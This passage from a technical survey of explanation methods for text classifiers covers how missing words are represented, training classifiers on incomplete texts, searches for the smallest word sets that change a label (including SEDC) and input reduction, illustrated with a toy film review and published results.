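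Kim and colleagues had left the mask symbol out of their comparison because it never appears when the classifier is fine-tuned, and they thought it would obviously cause trouble. Surprisingly, it was one of the two safest choices, perhaps because some of what BERT learned about it in pretraining survives fine-tuning. The poor result for averaging is also surprising, but harder to interpret. When half the words are missing, a language model can fill the gaps with fluent text that expresses the opposite opinion. Accuracy then falls because the new words are misleading, even if the text looks ordinary to the classifier. For averaging, accuracy therefore seems to me a weak measure of how unusual the input is.

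The choice of rule mattered much less when the classifier was also trained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues call this Counterfactual Training. Each training batch also contains a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between rules almost vanished. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Hase and colleagues didn't train with averaging because it would have required too much computation.

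The retrained classifiers often had worse sufficiency and comprehensiveness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best explanations found by a random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for ordinary BERT classifiers and 31.6 for the retrained ones. On SNLI, retraining worsened sufficiency from −1.5 to 15.4. Hase and colleagues think strange inputs make good scores on both measures easy to get, because they make it easier to find a set of words whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or 1. The ordinary classifiers' better scores are therefore no reason to prefer them.

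In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended this training to any number of missing words. Half of the texts in each batch stay complete, and each of the others has its own masking rate, drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with this method on 16 datasets without losing accuracy on complete texts, although training sometimes took about twice as many passes through the data.

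Madsen, Reddy and Chandar tested classifiers on fully masked texts. Such a text contains no information except its length, so a classifier should do at least as well on it as one that always guesses the most common label. Classifiers failed this check after ordinary fine-tuning and passed it after masked fine-tuning. The researchers also ran a statistical test comparing the network's internal activity on masked test texts with its activity on masked validation texts, because an explanation method selects which words to mask, while training masks them at random. The masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. With a classifier trained this way, leave-one-out scores and a search over masking orders were the most faithful of nine explanation methods. The researchers could not measure how much the training itself had improved faithfulness, since by their own argument the faithfulness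 test is invalid for an ordinary classifier.

### A second look at averaging

Kim and colleagues' main evidence for averaging was a deletion test. They replaced the highest-scoring words one by one, up to 20% of the text, and plotted the classifier's probability. A good explanation makes the probability drop fast, so the area under the curve is small. The area was 0.497 for averaging, 0.517 for the unknown symbol and 0.528 for the padding symbol. However, BERT supplied the replacement words in this test, as it does in averaging.

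Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, suspected that this favoured the method. They repeated the experiment with fine-tuned BERT classifiers, using the ten likeliest replacements for each word, and added two things: a version of the test that deletes words outright, and plain deletion as a competing method. These are the areas under the curve, where lower is better:

| Dataset | What the test does with a word | Averaging | Padding symbol | Unknown symbol | Plain deletion |
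|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Replaces it using BERT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | Deletes it | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | Replaces it using BERT | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | Deletes it | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

(e-SNLI adds human markings of important words to SNLI.) When the test switches to deletion, averaging falls from first place to last and plain deletion moves to first. Taking replacements from RoBERTa instead of BERT gave the same pattern on SST-2. Plain deletion has an advantage on this test because leave-one-out scoring by deletion ranks first the word whose deletion lowers the probability most, and the test begins by deleting that word. No other method can do better at the first step. Pham and colleagues point out that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can have the same bias, since they also remove words by some rule.

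They then compared averaging with plain deletion on four measures that do not follow this pattern. For two of these, they removed the highest-scoring words from every training and test text, trained a new classifier on what was left and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy means the removed words were more useful. One version deletes the words and the other replaces them using BERT. On SST-2, accuracy started at 92.6%. Deleting the top 10% of words lowered it to 74.6% when plain deletion had chosen them, 76.2% when averaging had, and 89.2% when they were chosen at random. The difference between plain deletion and averaging here was the only statistically significant one in six comparisons of the two methods.

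The third measure was agreement with words that people had marked, scored by combining precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Plain deletion scored higher on all three datasets, by a little on film reviews (0.534 against 0.519) and by a lot on MultiRC, a set of questions about long passages (0.232 against 0.093). This is evidence of plausibility, so it deserves less weight here than the other measures.

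The fourth test replaced the numbers in the classifier's last layer with random ones. An explanation of the classifier should then change a lot. On SST-2, 71% of the plain-deletion scores changed sign, but only 62% of the averaging scores did. The averaging scores also changed less in size.

### Words that are easy to guess

The formula partly explains why the output changes so little. The replacements include the original word, and putting it back changes nothing. If the language model gives that word a probability near 1, the average output is nearly the original output, however much the classifier relies on the word.

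Suppose that in the toy review "wonderful music, dull plot", the language model gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.95 and "loud" the remaining 0.05. The weighted average of the classifier's probabilities is then 0.700, so "wonderful" scores only 0.031. The classifier has not changed, so deleting "wonderful" still lowers its probability by 0.612.

Pham and colleagues found real cases in the phrase "hot air balloons". Given the other words, BERT predicted "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, "air" with 0.988 and "balloons" with 0.963. The three words' scores stayed near zero even when the researchers randomized the classifier's last layer three times. Such words are common. BERT's top prediction was the original word 49% of the time on film reviews, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, where longer passages provide more context. When the top prediction was correct, its probability averaged 0.81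 to 0.86.

Pham and colleagues use the lower figure to derive a ceiling of 0.19 on the word's score, because only 19% of the weight is left for other words. This ceiling applies to differences in probability, but both papers use log-odds, where the ceiling can be much higher. If the classifier's original probability is 0.999 and every other word reduces it to 0, the average is 0.809 and the score is 7.9 in base-2 log-odds. For a word as predictable as "hot", the highest possible score from the same starting probability is about 0.4. The flaw is therefore severe for words that are almost certain, but less so for the typical correct guess.

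Harbecke and Alt interpret the score they get by averaging as the value of the information a word adds. This can justify giving a predictable word a low score, since a reader could have filled it in. The score is legitimate, but it depends on the language model as much as on the classifier. On this evidence, plain deletion is at least as good for finding out which words the classifier used, and it takes far less computation.

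### When many words are missing

Pham and colleagues also measured how much harm the unnatural texts do:

| Change to each text | Film reviews | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the tokens deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

The figures are losses of accuracy in percentage points. These classifiers have little trouble with a text that is missing one word, so there is little to gain from a natural replacement. But accuracy only reflects changes in the label. The comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" distorted the probability by 0.089 without changing the label, and a word's score depends on such shifts in probability.

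The bottom row corresponds to LIME, which deletes about half the words in each altered copy. Here natural replacements did help. Pham and colleagues filled each gap with the word BERT rated most likely, then tested the explanations by removing the top words and training new classifiers. With 30% of the words deleted, accuracy fell further with the new version of LIME, to 70.8%, than with the original, to 77.5%. With 10% deleted, the figures were 74.0% and 75.5%. The new version also did better when the test used BERT to replace the words instead of deleting them, though by only 0.1 points at 30%. Its highlights matched people's slightly less well than the original's did.

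A replacement rule that works for leave-one-out scores may therefore not work for a method that removes words until little of the text is left.

### Must training include the gaps?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds the out-of-distribution objection into its definition of faithfulness. It calls an attribution faithful only if the scores correctly predict what happens when the input changes and the model's training covered changes of that kind. The paper names the second requirement "validity". By this standard, a score based on a zero vector, a random token or an arbitrary mask reflects how the model extrapolates, and a score can be valid only if the model has a trained representation of "nothing here".

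Their model, Steerling-8B, has one because it learned language by restoring masked tokens in texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens hidden. An input token's score is how much the output token's logit falls when the mask symbol replaces the input token. The loss in performance appears moderate, since the model's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similarly sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Even a perfectly trained mask would not solve the problem of redundancy, because "great" and "wonderful" would each still score zero in the full toy review.

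Most language models have no such training, yet people mask their inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask symbol and states that this avoids out-of-distribution artifacts. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, rejected masks for models that write text from left to right, because the outputs were degenerate. They used two other methods. One deletes the words, and the other fills the gaps with words from other texts, after filtering out words that give away a label. The claim that masking avoids artifacts needs evidence that the particular model treats its mask as an absence, which common practice in the field does not provide.

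*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the need for retraining. It studies missingness bias, a systematic shift towards certain labels when parts of the input are missing. For instance, one of the paper's image classifiers tended to label brain scans "healthy" when black squares covered parts of them, even with the tumour still visible. The paper measures the bias by comparing how often the model assigns each label to complete and to incomplete inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match. If a two-label classifier labels 50% of complete texts negative but 80% of masked texts negative, the bias is 0.193.

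Their correction adjusts the model's final scores without changing the model itself. If *z* is the list of scores for the labels, the corrected list is *Wz* + *b*. An optimizer chooses the numbers in *W* and *b* so that the corrected output for an incomplete input matches the model's original label for the complete one. This optimization problem is convex, so the optimizer can't get stuck in an inferior local solution. Sridhar and colleagues tested the method on medical images, tables and questions, with Llama-3.1-8B answering the questions. It often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did, while deletion and similar replacement rules gave inconsistent results. Built-in support for missing values wasn't reliable either, and made the bias worse on two of the tabular datasets.

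The correction is useful for a model that nobody can retrain, provided its scores are available. But it can match the label frequencies without responding correctly to each missing word. It learns to restore the original label even when a text has lost its decisive words and the label should change. For a classifier with a single logit *z*, it also can't reorder leave-one-out scores as long as *a* is positive, because it applies the same formula, *az* + *b*, to every text with one word missing. The word whose removal lowered the logit most still comes first.

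Retraining has the opposite drawback, since it explains a new classifier and leaves open whether the old one used the same words. For a classifier already in use, it is more practical to compute the scores under more than one replacement rule. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) and, for breast scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) report that rankings of explanation methods also change with the rule. A word that scores highly under both deletion and blocked attention is therefore a safer finding than one that scores highly only when a particular symbol replaces it.

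## How do greedy searches find a small set of words that changes the label?

Leave-one-out scores don't reveal that "great" and "wonderful" together decide the toy review's label. Finding such a group means erasing several words at once. For a text *D*, the task is to find

min |*E*| such that label(*D* without *E*) ≠ label(*D*)

where *E* is a set of words from the text and |*E*| is the number of words in it. The solution is a smallest decision-changing set. "Smallest" is a stronger requirement than "minimal". A text can have a minimal set of two words and another of five, if no part of either changes the label by itself, but only the pair is smallest.

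### Too many sets to try

The obvious method is to test each word alone, then every pair, then every triple, and so on until the label changes. This always finds a smallest set. In the toy review it takes at most 21 runs, six for single words and 15 for pairs. In a review of 200 different words, testing every set of up to six words takes about 85 billion runs, or more than two and a half years at a thousand runs per second.

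Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, timed an exhaustive search on a classifier that guesses people's gender from the films they have watched. The films correspond to words in a text. For a user who had watched 34 films, the search took 117 minutes to find the smallest set whose removal changed the label, which contained six films. For a user with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after checking the sets of four, of which there are more than 20 million.

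A faster exact method is unlikely to work for every neural network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) considers classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and asks whether changing at most *k* inputs can flip the output. This question is easy for a linear classifier but NP-complete for a network with several layers. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that stays manageable as the input grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

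The changes in that paper include switching on inputs that were absent, but the problem is just as hard when only erasure is allowed. A small neural network can implement a classifier that has a list of word pairs and labels a text positive if both words of any pair are present. Changing the label then requires erasing at least one word from every pair in the text. Finding the fewest words that do this is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. According to *Hard to Explain* (2024), the problem remains hard for multilayer networks even if explanations have to rely on inputs that resemble the training data. These results concern the worst case, and a typical film review may be much easier.

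### One ranking, fresh scores or several candidates

Practical methods give up the guarantee and test only sets that look promising. The fastest one scores every word once, by leave-one-out or any other method, and erases words in that order until the label changes. Greedy erasure recalculates the scores after every removal, because removing one word can change the importance of the rest. Neither method restores a word after erasing it.

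Beam search keeps the best k sets of each size, where k is called the beam width, and tries adding every remaining word to each of them. Best-first search keeps all the sets it has tried and always extends the most promising one, whatever its size, so it can drop a poor early choice and return to a different set.

In the toy review, "cast" has the highest leave-one-out score. "Great", "music", "plot" and "wonderful" tie at zero, and "dull" comes last. If alphabetical order breaks ties, the methods give these results:

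| Method | Set found in the toy review | Runs to find six words out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | cast, great, music, plot, wonderful | 205 |
| Greedy erasure | cast, great, wonderful | 1,185 |
| Beam search, width two | great, wonderful | at most 2,170 |
| Every set up to size six | great, wonderful | about 85 billion |

The single ranking does badly because it isn't updated after "great" is erased, when "wonderful" becomes decisive. Greedy erasure accounts for this, but only after it has erased "cast". Beam search succeeds because it keeps {"great"} as a second candidate alongside {"cast"}. This was partly luck, because a beam of two would also have missed the pair if the tie had gone to "music".

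### The SEDC algorithm

The algorithm of Martens and Provost is a best-first search named SEDC, for Search for Explanations for Document Classification. It needs only the classifier's label and score for each altered text. Their listing has 30 lines, which do the following:

1. In lines 1–5, the program classifies the full document, records the label and score, and sets up an empty list of explanations and an empty list of sets to extend.
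2. In lines 6–15, it erases each word in turn. If the label changes, the word is an explanation. If not, the word joins the list of sets to extend, along with the new score.
3. Line 16 starts a loop that repeats the remaining steps up to 30 times.
4. In line 17, the program picks the set whose removal has lowered the score the most.
5. In line 18, it forms every set that consists of this one plus one more word from the document.
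6. In line 19, it discards the new sets that contain an explanation it has already found. This is the pruning step.
7. In lines 20–30, it erases each remaining set and sorts it into one of the two lists, as in step 2.

Pruning avoids padded explanations. If erasing "hate" and "furious" changes the label, there is no point in testing "hate", "furious" and "never".

The printed listing omits the step of removing a set from the list after extending it. Without that step, the search would get stuck on the toy review. The best single word to erase is "cast", which lowers the logit to 1, and erasing a second word as well never lowers it further. If ties go to the earlier entry, line 17 keeps picking {"cast"} until the loop ends. Ramon and colleagues added a rule that the program may extend each set only once.

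With that rule, SEDC finds {"cast", "great", "wonderful"} in the second round. If the search continues, it tries every other set that leaves the logit at 1, such as {"cast", "music"}, before it returns to {"great"}, so it doesn't find the pair {"great", "wonderful"} until round 13. Pruning does not help, because it removes only sets that contain a known explanation, and the pair is smaller than the known one.

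When only the shortest explanations matter, Martens and Provost also discard every set longer than the shortest explanation found so far, which is called branch-and-bound. In the toy review, this lets the search find the pair sooner, in round six. Ramon and colleagues stop the search at its first explanation, which would return the three words.

### Why it works for linear classifiers

Martens and Provost proved that the first explanation SEDC finds for a linear classifier with two labels is always as small as possible. In a linear classifier, each word adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the other words present. The search therefore erases the word with the largest contribution, then the one with the second largest, and so on. Suppose the label changes after the search erases *k* words. Erasing the first *k* − 1 words did not change the label, and no other set of *k* − 1 words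 can subtract more from the score. So no smaller set can change the label.

The toy classifier would be linear if "great" and "wonderful" each added its own bonus of 3. The review's logit would then be 4.5. Erasing "great" would lower it to 1.5, then erasing "wonderful" would lower it to −1.5, and the search would end without erasing "cast".

The proof also covers logistic regression, because converting the score into a probability doesn't change the order of the words. It holds for word-count inputs if erasing a word removes every occurrence. It doesn't cover classifiers that choose among more than two labels by combining several linear models, since erasing a word may lower one label's score and raise another's.

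In a nonlinear classifier, a word's contribution depends on which other words are present. In the full toy review, "cast" contributes 0.5 and "great" contributes nothing, so the search picks "cast" over "great". But once "wonderful" is erased, "great" contributes 3. The argument about the top *k* − 1 words fails because the contributions it ranks are no longer fixed.

Redundancy can also leave the search with no basis for choosing what to erase next. Ramon and colleagues found that with some nonlinear classifiers, erasing any single input left the score unchanged. SEDC then had to extend an arbitrary set, sometimes several times in a row, and reached their limit of 50 rounds before the label changed. They saw this most clearly when predicting gender from Facebook likes, where SEDC found a set that changed the label in 95.7% of cases with a linear classifier but only 70.3% with a neural network.

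SEDC had much less trouble with the three text collections. With nonlinear classifiers, it explained every case in two collections of tweets and 99.5% in a collection of newsgroup posts. The tweets had only eight or nine usable words on average, so there were few combinations to search. The newsgroup posts were longer, at about 63 words, and using scores to guide the search clearly helped. The median set contained one word, compared with eight for a method that picked words at random.

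### Restoring the words that weren't needed

A clean-up pass can repair a set that is too large. It puts the erased words back one at a time. If the label stays changed, the word was unnecessary and remains in the text. If the original label returns, the program erases the word again. Here is greedy erasure on the toy review, followed by the clean-up:

| Step | Words missing | Logit | Probability | Label |
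|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1.5 | 0.818 | positive |
| Erase "cast" | cast | 1 | 0.731 | positive |
| Erase "great" | cast, great | 1 | 0.731 | positive |
| Erase "wonderful" | cast, great, wonderful | −2 | 0.119 | negative |
| Restore "cast" | great, wonderful | −1.5 | 0.182 | negative |
| Try restoring "great" | wonderful | 1.5 | 0.818 | positive |
| Try restoring "wonderful" | great | 1.5 | 0.818 | positive |

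Only "cast" can stay in the text, which leaves {"great", "wonderful"}. The clean-up took three runs. It would also reduce the five words from the single ranking to the same pair.

Restoring words one at a time does not always produce a minimal set. In a nonlinear classifier, restoring two words together may preserve the new label even though restoring either one alone does not. Martens and Provost therefore also allow testing combinations of words, which guarantees a minimal set, but a set of 30 words has about a billion combinations.

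A minimal set is not always the smallest, because a smaller set that uses different words may exist. Martens and Provost looked for smaller sets by exchanging two words of an explanation for one new word, then three for two, and so on. The extra search took up to two hours per explanation and shortened fewer than 1% of them, each by only one word, so they dropped it. This result is weaker evidence than it may seem that the original sets were nearly optimal, because they skipped any exchange with more than 5,000 combinations to test. By their count, exchanging three words on a page of 100 words involves 147,440 combinations.

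They never needed the clean-up pass in their experiments either. For linear classifiers this follows from the proof. Their nonlinear classifiers may have had few words that acted as substitutes for each other. The same may not be true of a modern language model, and restoring words one at a time takes only one run per erased word.

### What SEDC found on web pages

The main test of SEDC used 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, from a company that helps advertisers avoid such pages. The vocabulary contained 73,730 words. Martens and Provost trained two support vector machines (SVMs), a type of classifier then popular for text. The linear SVM, which adds up word weights, classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly. The other was correct on 93.3% and used a radial basis function (RBF), which makes the score depend nonlinearly on how similar a page is to the training pages.

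These are the results for pages that the classifiers labeled as adult, with at most 30 words allowed in an explanation:

| | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Pages explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average size of the smallest set found | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
| Average number of sets found | 25 | 28 |
| Average time to the first set | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |
| Average time to all sets | 3 seconds | 187 seconds |

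The RBF classifier took longer because each run was slower, not because the search backtracked more. The two columns describe different classifiers, so the RBF classifier's smaller sets don't mean that the search worked better on it. The search time depends on the number of words on the page and in the explanation. A larger vocabulary doesn't slow the search down, which made the method practical for vocabularies that earlier explanation methods could not handle.

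Most of the unexplained pages probably contained so much evidence for their label that erasing 30 words wasn't enough to change it. On one page, the label changed only after the search had erased 40.

An average of 25 sets per page suggests that the pages contained a lot of redundant evidence, as Martens and Provost point out. But these are not 25 separate reasons, because sets can share most of their words. In one of their examples, the first three sets share six of their seven words, and the seventh is "ac", "access" or "all". Removing the six shared words brought the score so close to the threshold that removing almost any other word with a small positive weight could change the label.

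A fixed list of suspicious words would have been a poor substitute for the search. Even the 2,000 highest-weighted words in the linear classifier could explain fewer than half of 100 pages classified as adult. The explanations for those 100 pages used 810 different words, some of them Spanish.

### Smaller sets for mistaken labels

With the linear classifier, SEDC explained 90.3% of the false positives (harmless pages labeled as adult), using 9.2 words on average. It explained 76.0% of the true positives, using 15.3 words on average. The better results on false positives are useful because people most often want explanations of mistakes.

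Martens and Provost give no reason for the difference. The most likely reason is that false positives tend to start closer to the threshold, so the search doesn't have to lower the score as much. Their examples fit this reasonably well. A page with a starting score of 0.124 changed its label when "searches" and "airline" were removed. Two pages with scores of 0.409 and 0.467 needed eight and seven words removed, and one with a score of 1.501 needed 35. The strength of individual words also matters, since one true positive with a score of 0.895 needed only four removed. The paper does not report the average starting scores of the two groups, which would settle the question.

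The real gap may be larger than the gap between the averages. The averages can include only pages for which the search found an explanation, and the search failed more often on true positives, where the sets it missed were probably large. Some false positives were also not the classifier's mistakes. The page that needed 35 words contained "porn", "explicit" and "hardcore", and Martens and Provost concluded that the human label was probably wrong. Leaving out such pages would lower the average for false positives further.

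### Learning which words to erase

Li and colleagues replaced the search with a second neural network that learns to choose which words to erase. They call this network a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The classifier stays fixed. For each word in the text, the policy uses the classifier's internal representation of that word to decide whether to keep or erase it. The classifier then labels the remaining text.

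If the label has changed, the policy receives a reward of 1 / |*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of erased words. If not, it receives nothing. A penalty also discourages scattered erasures, so the full reward is

*R* = (1 / |*E*| if the label changed, otherwise 0) − *γ* × (number of switches)

A switch is a place within a sentence where the policy changes between keeping and erasing words, and *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. During training, the policy makes random choices, and those that lead to a higher reward than expected become more likely. Another network estimates the expected reward for each text.

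In the toy review, erasing {"great", "wonderful"} gives a reward of 1/2 before the penalty, and erasing "cast" as well lowers this to 1/3. Erasing "cast" alone gives no reward. The reward therefore does not encourage the mistake greedy erasure makes, which is to choose "cast" because erasing it slightly lowers the probability. The drawback is that the policy gets no signal of progress until the label changes.

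The penalty can also favour sets that are not minimal. "Great cast, wonderful" is an unbroken stretch at the start of the review, so erasing it involves one switch. Erasing only "great" and "wonderful" involves three, because "cast" is between them. With *γ* = 0.1, the reward is 0.233 for erasing all three words and 0.2 for erasing the pair. The policy would therefore learn to erase "cast" as well, although the label does not depend on it. Whole phrases are easier to read, but they may include words that aren't needed to change the label.

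Li and colleagues applied the method to hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. They collected about 870,000 reviews, averaging 120 words, in which guests had also rated aspects of the hotel from 1 to 5. The classifiers predicted the ratings for value, rooms, service and location. Because a hotel's ratings for different aspects tend to be similar, the researchers selected, for each aspect, the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the others. They trained policies for two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention to weigh words and sentences.

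The results are four example reviews with the erased words marked. Li and colleagues report that the policy picked out phrases about the right aspect, and that changing the LSTM's decisions required erasing more words, sometimes including passages about other aspects. They give no average set size, rate of changed labels or comparison with a greedy search, so readers cannot tell how close the learned sets came to the smallest ones.

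They also conclude from the memory network's clearer examples that it is the better classifier. It was more accurate on all four aspects, but the examples alone could not have shown this, because a messy set may come from a poorly trained policy as well as from a poor classifier. Both classifiers were weak. The LSTM predicted the rating for rooms correctly 29.8% of the time and the memory network 39.4%, compared with 42.0% for a simple SVM based on single words. If the LSTM's explanation for a room rating includes a sentence about breakfast, that may accurately reflect what the classifier used.

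A trained policy handles a new text in a single pass instead of the hundreds of runs a search needs. Language models don't even need this training. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) asks a model to name the three most important words in a customer review. To calculate a "decision-changing score", it masks chosen words and asks for replacements that reverse the review's sentiment. This test is easier to pass than erasure, because a word of praise can change the label even when the word it replaces has no weight, like "loud" in the toy classifier.

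## What remains when the unimportant words are erased?

The greedy searches above erase the most important words first and stop when the label changes. Input reduction instead erases the least important word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats for as long as the label stays the same. The remaining words are a sufficient subset, because the classifier still gives them the original label.

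Here is the procedure on the toy review, with leave-one-out scores and alphabetical order for ties:

| Step | Word with the lowest score | Its score | Probability without it | Words left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull | −0.107 | 0.924 | great, cast, wonderful, music, plot |
| 2 | great | 0 | 0.924 | cast, wonderful, music, plot |
| 3 | music | 0 | 0.924 | cast, wonderful, plot |
| 4 | plot | 0 | 0.924 | cast, wonderful |
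| 5 | cast | 0.043 | 0.881 | wonderful |
| 6 | wonderful | 0.612 | 0.269 | (label would change, so the word stays) |

Only "wonderful" remains, although two words have to be erased before the label changes. "Great" and "wonderful" tied in step 2, and "great" was erased because it comes first alphabetically. Erasing "wonderful" instead would have left "great" as the remaining word.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

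A word is necessary for a label if the label changes when only that word is missing. In the toy review, "great" and "wonderful" are each sufficient, but neither is necessary. In the earlier variant, which gives the bonus only when both words are present, both are necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. Leave-one-out scores measure necessity, while input reduction finds one sufficient set of words and doesn't show whether there are others.

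Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) use the example "I hate women" in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. A good hate-speech classifier should not treat "women" as sufficient for the label, since mentioning a group is not hateful. But it should treat the word as fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. A single importance score can't express both requirements, so they give each word a necessity score and a sufficiency score. For necessity, they replace random groups of words that include the word and measure how often the label changes. For sufficiency, they replace groups that leave the word in place and measure how often the label stays the same. Changing several words at once would give "great" and "wonderful" some necessity, because some of the groups contain both.

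### Questions of one or two words

Feng and colleagues expected input reduction to leave the words that people would consider important. In 2018 they tried it on three tasks, with models built around LSTMs. They shortened the question in SQuAD, where a model answers by selecting a passage from a paragraph, and in VQA, where the question is about a picture. In SNLI, the only ordinary text classification task of the three, they shortened the second of the two sentences.

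A beam search was used to get the shortest possible texts. At each step, it could erase any of the five least important words, with fewer choices as the text became shorter. Importance was estimated from gradients, which selected the same words as measuring the effect of leaving each word out.

Erasing the unimportant words reduced one SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to "did", yet the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In SNLI, "Two man is dancing on the street" became "dancing" and kept the label "contradiction", though confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. Overall, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

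Feng and colleagues then took 200 correctly classified examples per task and had one group of crowd workers do the same tasks with the original texts and another group with the reduced ones. They also showed workers each original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words removed at random, and asked which shortened version they preferred.

| Task | Average length after reduction (tokens) | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, reduced | Preferred the reduced text to the random one |
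|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

(SQuAD accuracy is F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer. The others are percentages.)

The preferences were close to even except on VQA, where people favoured the reduced questions, and on entailment, where they favoured the random cuts. Someone who sees only "dancing" and has to pick one of the three SNLI labels may well fall back on "neutral". That would explain why accuracy hardly changed for neutral examples and dropped below one in three for entailment.

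Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis and quiz questions, which have a single input text, but they chose the paired tasks because the missing information is more obvious there. This choice also makes the findings look more alarming than they might for film reviews, because "did" is no basis for answering a question about Tesla, while "wonderful" is a good reason to call a review positive.

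### Why nonsense keeps its label

One cause they identify is overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability but never teaches it to be unsure about meaningless text. Their clearest example is the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", asked about a paragraph that says where two teams practised. "Broncos" was removed first, leaving no way to tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence stayed near 0.9 through several more removals. Stopping training earlier did not help, since copies of the model saved after each pass through the data gave similar results.

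The other cause is that importance rankings shift after each removal, as with "advertisement" in the QuickBooks question. Words that would have mattered can be removed while their score is low. A shift isn't always a fault, though. In the toy review, the score of "wonderful" rises from 0 to 0.547 once "dull" and "great" are removed, which correctly reflects the rule.

Some of the one-word remainders may also have a simpler explanation. The classifier labels both the toy review "dull plot" and an empty text negative, so input reduction erases both words without changing the prediction. In SQuAD, the paragraph stays complete while the question shrinks. If the paragraph has one obvious candidate for an answer, the model may select it whatever the question is, and "did" may remain only because some word had to be last. Running the model with the question fully erased would show whether the last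 word has an effect.

Feng and colleagues argue that an odd remainder is the fault of the model, not the method. The model gives the same answer without "Broncos", so a low score for that word is correct, however unreasonable it seems. This argument is convincing for the first removal but less so for the final fragment, because the fact that "did" preserves the answer in isolation doesn't show that it contributed to the answer in the full question. The search also tries many out-of-distribution inputs and keeps the shortest one that preserves the answer. A bizarre remainder is therefore good evidence that the model handles fragments badly, but weaker evidence about how it processed the original text.

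### Training a model to be unsure

The remedy Feng and colleagues propose is to continue training the model on its own reduced texts. They maximise

Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*) + *λ* Σ *H*(*p*(· | *x̃*))

where the first sum covers ordinary examples *x* with their correct labels *y*, and the second covers reduced texts *x̃*. *H* is entropy, which is highest when the model gives every label the same probability, and *λ* sets how much the second sum counts. The model thus learns to keep its answers on complete texts and to have no opinion about the fragments.

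| Task | Model accuracy before and after | Reduced length before and after | People's accuracy on reduced texts before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 |
| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | entailment 27.66 → 32.37; neutral 52.66 → 50.50; contradiction 60.60 → 63.90 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 |

The Tesla question now stopped at "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Longer remainders are partly to be expected because the training penalises confidence on short ones, and longer texts give people more information. The comparison with random cuts of the same length is therefore better evidence. On SQuAD, the share of people who preferred the reduced question to the random cut rose from 53.70% to 62.75%, but on VQA it barely changed.

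Training the classifier to be unsure about randomly shortened texts helped neither its accuracy nor the length of the remainders. Counterfactual Training, which did succeed, also uses random gaps but teaches the classifier to keep the correct label. These results don't conflict, because the right approach depends on the fragment. For example, a sentiment classifier should not be taught to be unsure about "wonderful".

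### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, turned the same idea into a method that looks for several pieces of evidence. A sufficient input subset is a smallest possible set of words that keeps the classifier's output at or above a chosen threshold when everything else is masked. The search works as follows:

1. Mask the word whose loss leaves the output highest, and repeat until every word is masked, even if the output falls below the threshold on the way.
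2. Restore words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold. These words are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset for good and repeat the search on the other words.
4. Stop when the remaining words no longer reach the threshold.

Step 1 continues to the end because the classifier's confidence can fall below the threshold and later recover. On one image of a handwritten 9, it rose back above the threshold with far fewer pixels visible than when it fell. Input reduction would have stopped when the confidence fell.

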